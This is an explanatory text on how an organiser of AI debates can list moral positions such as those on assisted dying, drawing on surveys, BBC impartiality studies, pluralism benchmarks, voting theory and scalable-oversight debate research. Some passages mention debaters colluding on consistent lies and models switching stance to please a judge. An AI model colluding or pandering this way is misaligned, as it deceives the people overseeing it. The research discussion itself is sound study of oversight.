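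## Listing the positions that people hold

An organiser who has decided that a moral question is open still has to work out what the answers are. Parliaments vote for or against assisted dying, but the people who argue about it hold at least three positions on who should qualify:

- **A:** allow it for no one.
- **B:** allow it for terminally ill adults.
- **C:** allow it for any competent adult with unbearable suffering.

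"Competent" here means able to understand the decision and make it. People hold all three positions today. Most countries follow A. Oregon has followed B since 1997, and the British House of Commons voted for a version of it in 2025. The Netherlands and Belgium come close to C, although they require the suffering to have a medical cause. A debate between any two of these positions leaves out the third, even though each resembles the law somewhere.

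A quick way to test a list like this is to imagine a few patients and ask what each position implies for them.

| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has three months to live, in pain that doctors cannot relieve | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has three months to live, is comfortable, and wants to choose when to die | No | Yes | No |
| Has a chronic illness, could live for decades, and finds the suffering unbearable | No | No | Yes |
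| Is 90 and healthy, is not suffering, and feels that life is complete | No | No | No |

Most people who hold C think of it as wider than B, but C as written excludes the comfortable patient, whom B covers. An organiser who wants C to include everyone covered by B should say so in the wording.

All three positions would deny the healthy 90-year-old help to die, yet people disagree about this case, so the list is missing a position. In February 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the right to choose one's own death does not depend on being ill. The ruling suggests a fourth position, which would allow help for any competent adult who has made a settled decision. The organiser may have good reasons to leave it out of a short debate, but should do so deliberately.

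### The French citizens' convention

In France, 184 citizens chosen by lot met in Paris from December 2022 to April 2023 to discuss the end of life, and drew up their own list of positions. The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, had asked them whether the existing rules suited the different situations people face or needed changing, which is a much more open question than "for or against?".

About three quarters of those who voted wanted the law to allow some kind of active help to die, but they disagreed about the method. In assisted suicide, patients take the lethal drug themselves, and in euthanasia someone else gives it to them. The convention recorded support for four arrangements: assisted suicide only, euthanasia only, assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception, and a free choice between the two. Members also disagreed about whether a patient had to be close to death and whether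 minors should qualify. The minority who opposed any change wanted the state to improve palliative care and properly apply a 2016 law that already let doctors sedate dying patients until death before going further.

Positions A, B and C cover only the disagreement over who should qualify. A supporter of B who would let patients drink a prescribed drug, but would never let a doctor inject one, has no separate place on the list. Combining B and C with each of the four methods gives eight positions, and A makes nine. Few organisers would want nine speakers. A debate about eligibility can reasonably keep A, B and C, provided the judge knows that the method is a separate question.

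Neither list should include better palliative care as a rival to B or C, because supporters of assisted dying at the convention also wanted better palliative care. It becomes a separate position only when someone says that assisted dying must wait until such care is available to everyone.

### What a yes-or-no question hides

Academic philosophers spend more time than most people stating their disagreements precisely, and they rarely divide into two camps. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, and they published their analysis as *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). One question asked which general theory of ethics they accepted or leaned towards. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 37%. Deontology, which starts from duties and rights, had 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results,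 had 31%. These figures add up to 100% only by coincidence, since respondents could choose more than one theory and some chose none. A debate between a consequentialist and a deontologist, a common pairing in textbooks, would leave out virtue ethics, the most popular answer.

The three theories often lead to the same practical conclusion, and people who share a theory often reach different ones, so not every practical question needs three speakers.

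Philosophers' answers about eating animals can look closely or lopsidedly divided, depending on where a yes-or-no question draws the line. The survey offered three main options, and 48.0% of philosophers chose omnivorism, 26.5% vegetarianism and 18.4% veganism. If the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat, the vegetarians join the vegans and the result is close. But if it is whether it is wrong to eat any animal product, the vegetarians join the omnivores, and the vegans are outnumbered about four to one. Both summaries are accurate, but a judge who saw only one of them would not learn that there were three groups.

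Reducing a question to two sides leaves out every other answer. In the footbridge case, 56% of the philosophers would not push the man and 22% would. The rest, about a fifth, gave another answer or none. Counting only those who chose one of the two main answers would change the split to 72% to 28% and make the majority look larger than it was.

The survey let respondents say that they were undecided, that they accepted a combination of the options or an alternative to them, that the question was too unclear to answer, or that it had no correct answer. An organiser should handle each of these replies differently. A combined or alternative view may be a seriously held position that needs a speaker. Undecided people have no position to defend, but they should be counted in any report of how opinion divides. Complaints that the question is unclear are a reason to rewrite it. Someone who thinks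 the question has no correct answer is rejecting the debate's premise, and may deserve a chance to argue that.

In Gallup's 2023 poll on abortion, 34% of Americans wanted it to be legal under any circumstances, 13% wanted it to be illegal in all circumstances, and 51% wanted it to be legal only under certain circumstances. When Gallup asked the same people to choose a label, 52% said "pro-choice" and 44% said "pro-life". A debate between a pro-choice speaker and a pro-life speaker would divide the largest group, and would probably give both speakers an incentive to defend a view that most people who chose their label reject.

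### From the seesaw to the wagon wheel

The BBC abandoned two-sided balance in 2007, at least in its written policy. John Bridcut's report for the BBC Trust, which then governed the corporation, compared the old approach to a seesaw and suggested a wagon wheel with many spokes instead. The spokes are unevenly spaced, some stop short of the rim, and a spoke need not have another opposite it. Positions B and C are like two of these spokes, because they disagree without being opposites. The BBC then wrote the report's recommendations into its editorial policy.

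Five years later, the BBC Trust asked researchers at Cardiff University whether programmes had changed. In *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review Content Analysis*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues compared coverage of immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the European Union from 15 October to 15 November 2007 with coverage from the same dates in 2012. They found 500 stories on television, radio and the BBC website, and recorded 2,165 sources, meaning people or organisations that the BBC quoted or referred to. They recorded up to 16 sources per story and noted details such as occupation, party and sex.

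Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues found a slight increase in the breadth of opinion but no clear statistical evidence that the BBC's approach had changed. Politicians and their spokespeople rose from 49% of sources in 2007 to 55% in 2012. Among sources with a known party, the share from the Conservative and Labour parties fell from 86% to 75%, as debate about Scottish independence brought in the Scottish National Party. The number of trade unionists fell from 16 to none. The researchers also suggested that the wagon wheel model may be hard to use in hard news, where reporters concentrate on what has happened rather than on what people think about it.

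Counting sources is an imperfect way to measure the range of views. In *Rethinking balance and impartiality in journalism?* (2017), Wahl-Jorgensen, Berry and colleagues point out that quoting many people does not guarantee a wide range of views, so they also read a selection of the stories closely. The *Today* programme's report on the EU budget on 1 November 2012 quoted several politicians, but mostly about whether David Cameron was a strong negotiator, and listeners heard little about the different things people wanted from Europe. Conversely, the UK Independence Party supplied only 1.4% of the party sources in 2012, but Conservative politicians gave its Eurosceptic views plenty of airtime.

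People drew different conclusions from the review. The BBC Trust took the accompanying report by Stuart Prebble as evidence of an "impressive" breadth of opinion. Civitas' *BBC impartiality review was compromised by personal connections* publicised a study that attacked Prebble's links to the BBC and his use of the data. The study's writers work for Newswatch, a group that monitors the BBC for pro-EU bias. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues themselves concluded that the BBC had tried to change and failed. They blamed its habit of balancing a government politician with an opposition one, which protects the BBC because its funding is always under political attack.

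The organiser of an AI debate can repeat the BBC's mistake by adding speakers without adding positions. Three debaters who argue about whether a bill's safeguards are strict enough may all hold position B.

### Where to look for positions

Surveys are the easiest place to start. They can confirm that people hold a position, and some show how many do. But when respondents can choose only from the answers offered, a survey tends to reproduce its author's own list of positions. A blank box for other answers makes a question more useful for this purpose, even if the replies are harder to count. The results also depend on who took part. The PhilPapers Survey polled mainly philosophers, so it is little evidence of what nurses or imams think.

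The scholarly literature usually gives the most precise versions of a position and the best arguments for it. It misses views that are common among people who don't write papers. It also includes many positions that almost nobody holds, because philosophers build careers by defending new ones. The organiser can use surveys to find out which positions in the literature have supporters outside it.

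Public submissions can reveal positions that experts overlook. When the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee held an inquiry into assisted dying, more than 68,000 people replied through its online form. Relatives and carers may describe compromises that fit none of the usual labels, such as keeping assistance illegal but not prosecuting a husband who helps his wife to die out of love. English prosecutors have followed something close to this since 2010, when they published a policy that treats compassion as a factor against prosecution. Listing this view only under Position A would hide the compromise.

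People who write to committees tend to feel strongly, and campaigns send in hundreds of copies of the same letter. This would ruin an estimate of public opinion, but it does less damage to a list of positions, since one thoughtful letter is enough to show that a position exists. A bigger problem is that some people never write, probably including many of the most seriously ill people when the subject is assisted dying.

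The quickest method is to ask an AI model. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the moral considerations that 11 models and human writers listed for 100 cases. The models listed 5,748 considerations that the humans did not, and the humans listed 2,542 that the models did not. Nearly half of the models' extra items were points of practical wisdom. But people with different positions can weigh the same consideration, such as the risk that relatives will put pressure on a patient, so a model can list fifty considerations about assisted dying without mentioning C.

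The organiser should also avoid telling the model what he thinks. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. They found that the answers covered fewer of those opinions once the user had revealed a belief.

### How many views an AI model's answer covers

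Several research groups have tried to measure how much of the range of opinion a model's answer covers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave the name "Overton pluralism" to answers that include every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public. They count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition makes their definition broader than that of a live position, which requires reasons as well as supporters.

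Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people to match the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. The test works like this:

1. Each participant writes a short statement of their own view.
2. They rate how well answers from eight AI models represent that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
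3. They vote on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. An algorithm groups people who vote alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4.

An answer's coverage is the number of viewpoints it covers divided by the number the algorithm found, and a model's score is its average coverage across all questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it.

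One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Although the question offers two options, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six, so its coverage was 0.33. About 61% of participants held the first view, that the law should be stricter, and 5% held the second, a mixed view. Weighted by these shares, o4-mini's coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

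Across all 60 questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after an adjustment for difficulty, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight covered it raised the score only to 0.69. Merging lists from several models should therefore help, but may still leave gaps. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better. On the 15 political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19 in an automated version of the test, in which an AI model predicts the human ratings.

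These scores probably understate how well a model could list positions for an organiser. The models were answering ordinary questions, and nobody had asked them to list every position. An answer could also mention a view and still fail if the people who held it did not feel mostly represented.

The groups could also be tiny, because only about 60 people answered each question and the algorithm could treat one person as a group. On the death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of the nine viewpoints, but only 3.3% of participants, or about two people, held them. The unweighted score counts each of those viewpoints as much as the largest group's.

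Scores look much better when a test counts only two sides. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) also applies the term Overton pluralism to medical dilemmas with two possible recommendations. Models' explanations had an average coverage of 0.86, meaning they mentioned most of the values favouring each choice. This score is not directly comparable with OvertonBench scores, since mentioning a value is easier than satisfying the people who hold a view. But it shows that a model can get a high "pluralism" score while omitting every option beyond those two.

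### Even-handedness between two sides

Anthropic tests for a different quality, which it calls political even-handedness. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method that uses paired prompts, which ask a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political perspectives, such as an essay for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and one for the Republicans'. An AI grader compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model scores badly if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The grader also checks whether the model refuses either request and whether each response acknowledges opposing arguments.

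The test had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The main grader was a Claude model, but Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgements 92% of the time.

A model could get full marks on this test by writing equally good essays for A and C, without ever mentioning a third position, B. Coverage and neutrality may even conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to be the ones Americans had rated as more politically slanted, although this is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models.

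Paired prompts are still useful once the list is complete. In an assigned debate, the same model may have to argue for A, B and C, and the judge needs all three cases to be equally well made. An organiser could adapt paired prompts by requesting an essay for each position and comparing the essays in pairs, which takes three comparisons for three positions and six for four.

### When two positions count as distinct

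An organiser who worries about leaving something out may list the same view several times. Suppose the list contains A, C and three versions of B: one for patients expected to die within six months, one for patients expected to die within twelve, and one that adds approval by a court. Three of the five speakers would then defend help for the terminally ill. The list itself would create false balance, because the debate's judge would hear that case three times and might reasonably assume that it had the most support.

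Two conditions together make a good test of whether positions are distinct:

- There is a realistic case in which they give different answers.
- People who hold one of them would not accept the other's speaker as speaking for them.

B and C meet both conditions. The six-month and twelve-month versions of B meet only the first, because they differ on a patient with nine months to live, but most supporters of either version would be content with the same speaker. The two versions should share a speaker unless the debate is about the time limit.

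People can hold the same position for different reasons. A Catholic who believes that life is sacred and a disability campaigner who fears that disabled people will be pressured to die may both want to forbid assisted dying. If they would forbid it in every realistic case, they need only one speaker, who presents both arguments. But the campaigner might accept assisted dying if disabled people had proper care and support. That is a separate position, "not until conditions change", because a speaker who appeals to the sanctity of life cannot defend it.

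When AI models sort opinions, they sometimes count too many distinct views and sometimes treat different views as the same. In the tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online arguments, models tended to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. Mundada and colleagues used a model to decide whether an answer expressed a particular opinion. The model's judgments matched those of human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors came from treating subtly different opinions as the same.

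A peer reviewer also asked Mundada and colleagues how they knew that their groups were not paraphrases of each other, giving the example of "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms". They replied that human raters had preferred their groups to those of a leading rival method 65.5% of the time. This shows that their method is better than the rival, but not that its groups are free of duplicates. The reviewer's two phrases are also not clearly paraphrases, since someone in 1785 might have thought that sex between men was morally right while knowing that it was not socially acceptable.

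OvertonBench probably has some near-duplicates too. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group, but also of 49% of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that some groups' views differ only slightly. The algorithm found 19 viewpoints on firing government workers, but a debate on the subject probably wouldn't need 19 speakers. A person should compare any two positions that look alike before giving each a speaker.

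### Finding what is missing

The most direct way to find a missing position is to show the list to people who did not help write it. Following OvertonBench, the organiser could ask them to rate how well the closest position represents their view, and also to comment on what is wrong with it. A few low ratings are normal, but if many come from the same kind of person, such as hospice nurses, and their comments make the same point, the list is missing a position.

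*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, advises researchers to ask who proposed the views in a reference list and who judged them relevant. It also warns that automated judges' assessments need to be checked against people's, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. An AI model's judgment that a list is complete is therefore weak evidence that the list includes the views the model is most likely to miss.

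Researchers can also estimate how many positions are missing, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one person searches the literature and finds six positions, while another reads public submissions and finds five. Three positions appear on both lists, so together the lists contain eight different positions. The literature search found three of the five positions in the submissions, or 60%. If the two searches were independent, its six positions should also be about 60% of all positions, which gives an estimate of ten, with two still to find.

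With numbers this small, the result is only a reason to keep looking. It is also likely to be too low, because both searches find well-known positions and miss obscure ones. The method works worst when one list comes from an AI model and the other from the literature, since the model was trained on many of the same books and papers.

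## What a debate gains and loses by having two sides

Assisted dying could be allowed for no one (A), for terminally ill adults (B), or for any competent adult with unbearable suffering (C). These three positions do not fit neatly into a debate between two speakers. The organiser could add a third speaker, but AI debate has two for good reasons, most of which concern how to get honest arguments from the debaters rather than how many answers a question has.

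### Why the 2018 proposal had two debaters

Irving and colleagues made debate a zero-sum game so that neither debater gains by covering for the other's false claims. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead, but rejected the idea. Debate is needed because nobody has an independent test of honesty, and without such a test the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

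Having one opponent also keeps a debate short. Bob can win by finding a flaw in one of Alice's arguments, even if she gave five, so the debate can follow a single line of argument. In a debating competition, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving a point unanswered.

The rule against changing answers midway helps the honest debater. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could keep its options open and win if the judge guessed any wrong digit. People also shift positions in moral arguments. When pressed about a 25-year-old with depression, a speaker for position C might say he was only ever thinking of people who are dying. That is closer to position B, and a judge should count the switch against him.

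In theory, two debaters taking turns can also help a judge settle much harder questions than the judge could alone, as the comparison with PSPACE shows. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to work out. If one AI system offers an answer with its evidence, the judge can also settle questions that are slow to work out but quick to check, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. A second system that can object lets the judge test whether the answer survives every objection. Each further turn adds another layer of replies or objections. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, including finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on its length. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, not as a prediction about real debaters and human judges.

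Games with three or more players are harder to solve than games with two. In a two-player zero-sum game between Alice and Bob, whatever hurts Bob helps Alice, and a computer that can list all the possible strategies can find the best ones quickly. If Carol joins, Alice's best move depends on whether Bob and Carol are attacking her or each other. Finding stable strategies then becomes a problem in a class called PPAD, for which computer scientists think no fast general method exists. When Irving and colleagues wrote, the most impressive results from AI systems that learn by playing against themselves had also come from two-player games such as Go and chess. They thought a version of debate with many debaters might even be stronger if someone could solve the problems of training and judging it.

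None of these reasons depends on the question having two answers, and one of them fits moral questions badly. A supporter of B might appeal to mercy, to respect for patients' choices and to Oregon's record. If an opponent shows that Oregon's record is worse than the supporter claimed, B loses one reason but may still have the best case overall. Irving and colleagues recognised that many judgements combine several lines of evidence. They suggested that a debater could summarise how the considerations combine and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the considerations combine in a simple way, like numbers in a sum, and were unsure about other cases. This uncertainty is a serious gap because people who disagree about assisted dying often accept the same considerations but weigh them differently.

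Irving and colleagues also admitted that someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They were unsure whether arguments would move people away from their mistaken moral sentiments.

### Majority votes between two options

When a panel judges a debate, limiting it to two positions makes the verdict much easier to defend. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets three modest conditions:

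- Anonymity: it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, whatever they are.
- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one judge switches sides, the option that gains the vote wins.

Any other rule breaks at least one of these. A casting vote for the chair breaks anonymity. A rule that keeps the present law unless two thirds of the panel want a change breaks neutrality.

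*Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) examines choices among three or more options. Some rules still meet May's conditions, including those that award points for each place in a judge's ranking, but they have an awkward feature. Suppose seven judges rank the three positions on assisted dying, with two points for a first place and one for a second.

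| Number of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | B, A, C |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A wins with nine points, against eight for B and four for C. But if the organiser drops C, which came last, B beats A by four votes to three.

To exclude such results, Horan and colleagues add a fourth condition, that removing a losing option must not change the winner. In some cases there is a pairwise winner, meaning a position that a majority prefers to each rival when the two are compared alone. Across those cases, the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the pairwise winner. Horan and colleagues also proved that no rule meets all four across a range of cases more than slightly wider than this. The problem doesn't arise with two options, because either one beats the other or they tie.

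May's theorem applies only once someone has chosen the two options. A panel that decides between A and C by majority treats both fairly but ignores B. Counting votes neutrally also doesn't mean that the options have similar merit, since the theorem applies equally well to a vote on whether slavery is wrong.

### Open and assigned debate

The two debaters do not have to defend fixed positions. In the holiday example, Alice and Bob could each have named anywhere on earth. Alice could also have argued that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, as long as she could justify it. Irving and colleagues saw this freedom as a safeguard because both debaters can defend the answer they think is right, so the format does not require anyone to fool the judge.

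Many later experiments fixed both answers in advance, as Irving and colleagues had when they made one debater honest and the other a liar. This makes results easy to score, because the experimenter knows which debater has the right answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned debate with a partly open version, using nine sets of questions on subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics and science. When a question had several possible answers, the researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, kept the correct one and picked one wrong answer at random. Cutting four answers to two was harmless here because the correct one always survived, but an organiser who cuts four moral positions to two can't be sure of keeping the correct one.

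In the researchers' version of open debate, one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it chooses, and its opponent gets the other. The researchers reused the debates with assigned answers instead of running new ones. They treated as the protagonist whichever debater had been assigned the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. They compared this with open consultancy, in which a single AI system picks an answer and tries to persuade a judge who can ask it questions.

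Weaker AI models acted as judges. They did slightly better with consultancy when the protagonist or consultant had picked the right answer, but much better with debate when it had picked the wrong one, since an opponent was there to object. The protagonist or consultant picked correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type, so judges needed an opponent's objections in a minority of cases. The models are all old now, and the effects may differ in size for current ones, but it is plausible that an opponent's objections would help judges reject wrong answers with any model.

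This version of open debate still depends on having only two answers. With three, if the protagonist chooses B, the other debater could be assigned A or C, and someone has to decide which. Kenton and colleagues left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format in which one model proposes its own answer and a critic decides whether to agree, without having to defend a rival answer. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, and paired stronger debating models with weaker judges. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its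 claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

A critic that doesn't have to defend a position would be useful on a question with three answers. It could object both that B excludes people who may suffer for decades and that B puts pressure on the dying, without endorsing C or A. But the judge would learn only that B has faults, and would still need to know whether A and C have worse ones. Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks that a computer could mark, and they hypothesize that their results extend to subjects that are harder to check.

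### Open debate with a pairwise winner

To see what fully open debate might do with three positions, suppose 100 judges rank A, B and C as follows.

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 40 | C | B | A |

Suppose the majority decides each debate, the arguments change no one's ranking, and both debaters know the rankings. B beats A by 60 votes to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so B is the pairwise winner. If Alice names A, Bob can win with B or C. If she names C, he can win with B. If she names B, he can at best draw by also naming B. Both debaters should therefore name B.

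This holds in general. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a paper about training language models on people's preferences, analyses a game in which two players each choose a response and people compare the two. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing alone. If there is a pairwise winner, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. Without one, both players vary their responses in every equilibrium.

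An assigned debate could easily miss B. An organiser might give the two speakers A and C, because each is the first choice of 40 judges and they look like opposites. C would win by 60 to 40, although the panel prefers B to C by the same margin. Counting first choices would also miss B, which would come last with 20. In an open debate, the debaters find B because each looks for an answer that beats the other's.

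The drawback is that when both debaters name B, nobody argues for A or C. This hardly matters if the organiser only wants to know which position the panel would settle on. But it informs people poorly about a moral question, because 80 of the 100 judges would hear nobody defend their first choice. Open debate could avoid false balance between A and C and still produce the error of omission, this time by leaving out both of them.

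B's victory also depends on who is on the panel. A different 100 people might produce a different pairwise winner, and Alice would then do best to name that one, whatever the merits of the arguments.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how to drop the assumption that a debate changes no one's mind. In their model, both debaters pick answers at the same time and then argue. If both argue as well as possible, every pair of answers has a predictable value for each debater. The debaters can work backwards from those values, so choosing answers becomes a simple two-player zero-sum game. On this approach, the 60 to 40 split would be the panel's vote after hearing B and A argued as well as possible. Naming the position that beats every rival is still the best move, but the organiser can no longer find that position by polling the panel beforehand.

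### When there is no pairwise winner

Now suppose that the panel has different rankings.

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

Each of these orders makes sense. The 35 judges want no assisted dying and, failing that, as little as possible. The 33 want a law for the dying and would rather go too far than do nothing. The 32 think eligibility should depend on suffering. They believe a law for the dying alone would imply that dying people's lives are worth less, so they would rather have no law than B.

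A beats B by 67 votes to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. This pattern is called a cycle. Each judge is consistent, but no option beats both of the others.

Under the same assumptions as before, whoever answers second can always win. If Alice names A, Bob names C. If she names B, he names A, and if she names C, he names B. In the holiday example, Alice also answers first, and Irving and colleagues reasoned that she could win only by starting with the best destination, which assumes that there is one. A single judge with a consistent ranking always has a best destination, ties aside, but a panel may not. This panel has none, so Bob's victory would show only that he answered second.

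Making the debaters answer at the same time, as Kovařík and Carey do, removes this advantage but turns the debate into rock, paper, scissors. If Bob names A too often, Alice can take advantage by naming C. The only safe strategy is to pick one of the three positions at random, with equal probability. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) calls this kind of contest a tournament game, in which a player scores 1 for naming the option that the majority prefers, −1 for naming the other and 0 if both name the same one. Such a game always has exactly one equilibrium. In this case, each position would come out on top a third of the time, so a second debate with the same panel could easily reverse the result of the first, and an organiser who ran only one debate would have no way of knowing this.

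The equal thirds depend on letting the majority decide, because a win by 51 to 49 then counts as much as a win by 68 to 32. If the organiser instead picks one of the 100 judges at random to decide, the margins matter, because they determine each debater's chance of winning. A beats B by 34 votes, B beats C by 36 and C beats A by 30, so the debaters should name A 36% of the time, B 30% and C 34%. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) analyses a game with these payoffs as a method of collective choice. The method always selects the pairwise winner if there is one, so having a random judge decide instead of the majority would make no difference for the first panel.

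Assigning the positions removes the guessing, but it lets whoever chooses the pair choose the winner. C wins against A and loses against B.

If a large panel ranked three positions entirely at random, the chance of a cycle would be about 9%, and real opinions are rarely that scattered. Positions often lie on a scale, here from strict to permissive. If all the judges use the same scale and prefer positions closer to their own favourite, a cycle cannot happen. The second panel has a cycle because 32 of its members rank the middle position last. Such rankings are not rare on moral questions, since people who care about a principle may prefer either extreme to a compromise that violates it. Asking the judges to rank the positions before the debate would take a few minutes and show whether they start with a cycle, although the arguments could still create or remove one.

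### Debates in which one of two answers is true

People can learn from a debate with two assigned positions when one of them is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They wrote ten pairs on each topic, each with one true and one false statement. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research.

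Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

Debate raised the share of human judges who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not help. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

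Combining the judges' votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and took each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate in small groups before answering again, which made almost no difference. These results give some support to asking a panel to vote without conferring, at least when the question has a true answer.

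AI judges gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A debate format that helps people may therefore not help an AI judge.

Exactly one of the experiment's two statements was true, so a judge who recognized the false one could safely choose the other, even without understanding why it was true. Moral debates usually lack this advantage. In a debate between A and C, a judge who rejects the case for A still has to decide between B and C, and nobody has argued for B.

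### Moral questions with two stances

A year earlier, many of the same researchers had tried debate on subjective questions, which have no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 such questions: 50 dilemmas from cognitive science research, 200 moral scenarios with two possible actions, and 50 contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

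The researchers wanted to know whether a model argues better for a stance it already holds, so they needed questions on which the models had stable stances. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, told the models not to stay neutral, and then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's stance, which left 145 questions.

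This was a sensible filter for their purpose, but it may have removed the hardest questions. Some that remained look almost settled. In one, a judge must decide whether to take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and giving each answer a speaker and equal turns is a clear case of false balance. Other scenarios leave out an obvious alternative. In one of these, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam, knows that the student has had a hard time and needs to pass, and must decide whether to ignore it. The teacher could also stop the cheating and ask the school to let the student resit, but neither side of the debate would argue for that.

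In some conditions, a model could choose which of the two stances to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge would favour when they were given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own stance, but rarely switched without one. The three-position game predicts the same behaviour, since a debater trying to win should name whatever position the judge prefers. Open debate on a moral question may therefore reveal more about the judge's existing views than about the arguments. Withholding information about the judge seems a sensible precaution, although a capable model might still guess the judge's views.

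The debates themselves had a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective. The results depended heavily on which models were debating. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates overall, and 76% of those against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the debaters spoke in turn. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, o3 scored 110.7 in simultaneous debates and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, while the other two debaters scored below zero.

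All four models were also more persuasive when they defended the stance they already held. A debate between two copies of one model may therefore be unfair, because the copy arguing against the model's usual view may do worse. In a separate test, however, GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' views and rated those against a model's own stance as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation, so it is too early to say which side an organiser should try to help.

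Speaking order also influenced the judge, who favoured the second speaker by more than chance in five of the six model pairings when debaters took turns. An organiser can reduce this bias by having both debaters write each round without seeing the other's latest argument.

In repeated debates on the same question, the judge usually chose the same stance regardless of who defended it. The average agreement was 84.5% when the debaters spoke simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns and 77.7% in consultancy. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs had a large influence. But one stance may just have had the better arguments, as it surely did in the bribery case. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers did not measure the judge's beliefs beforehand.

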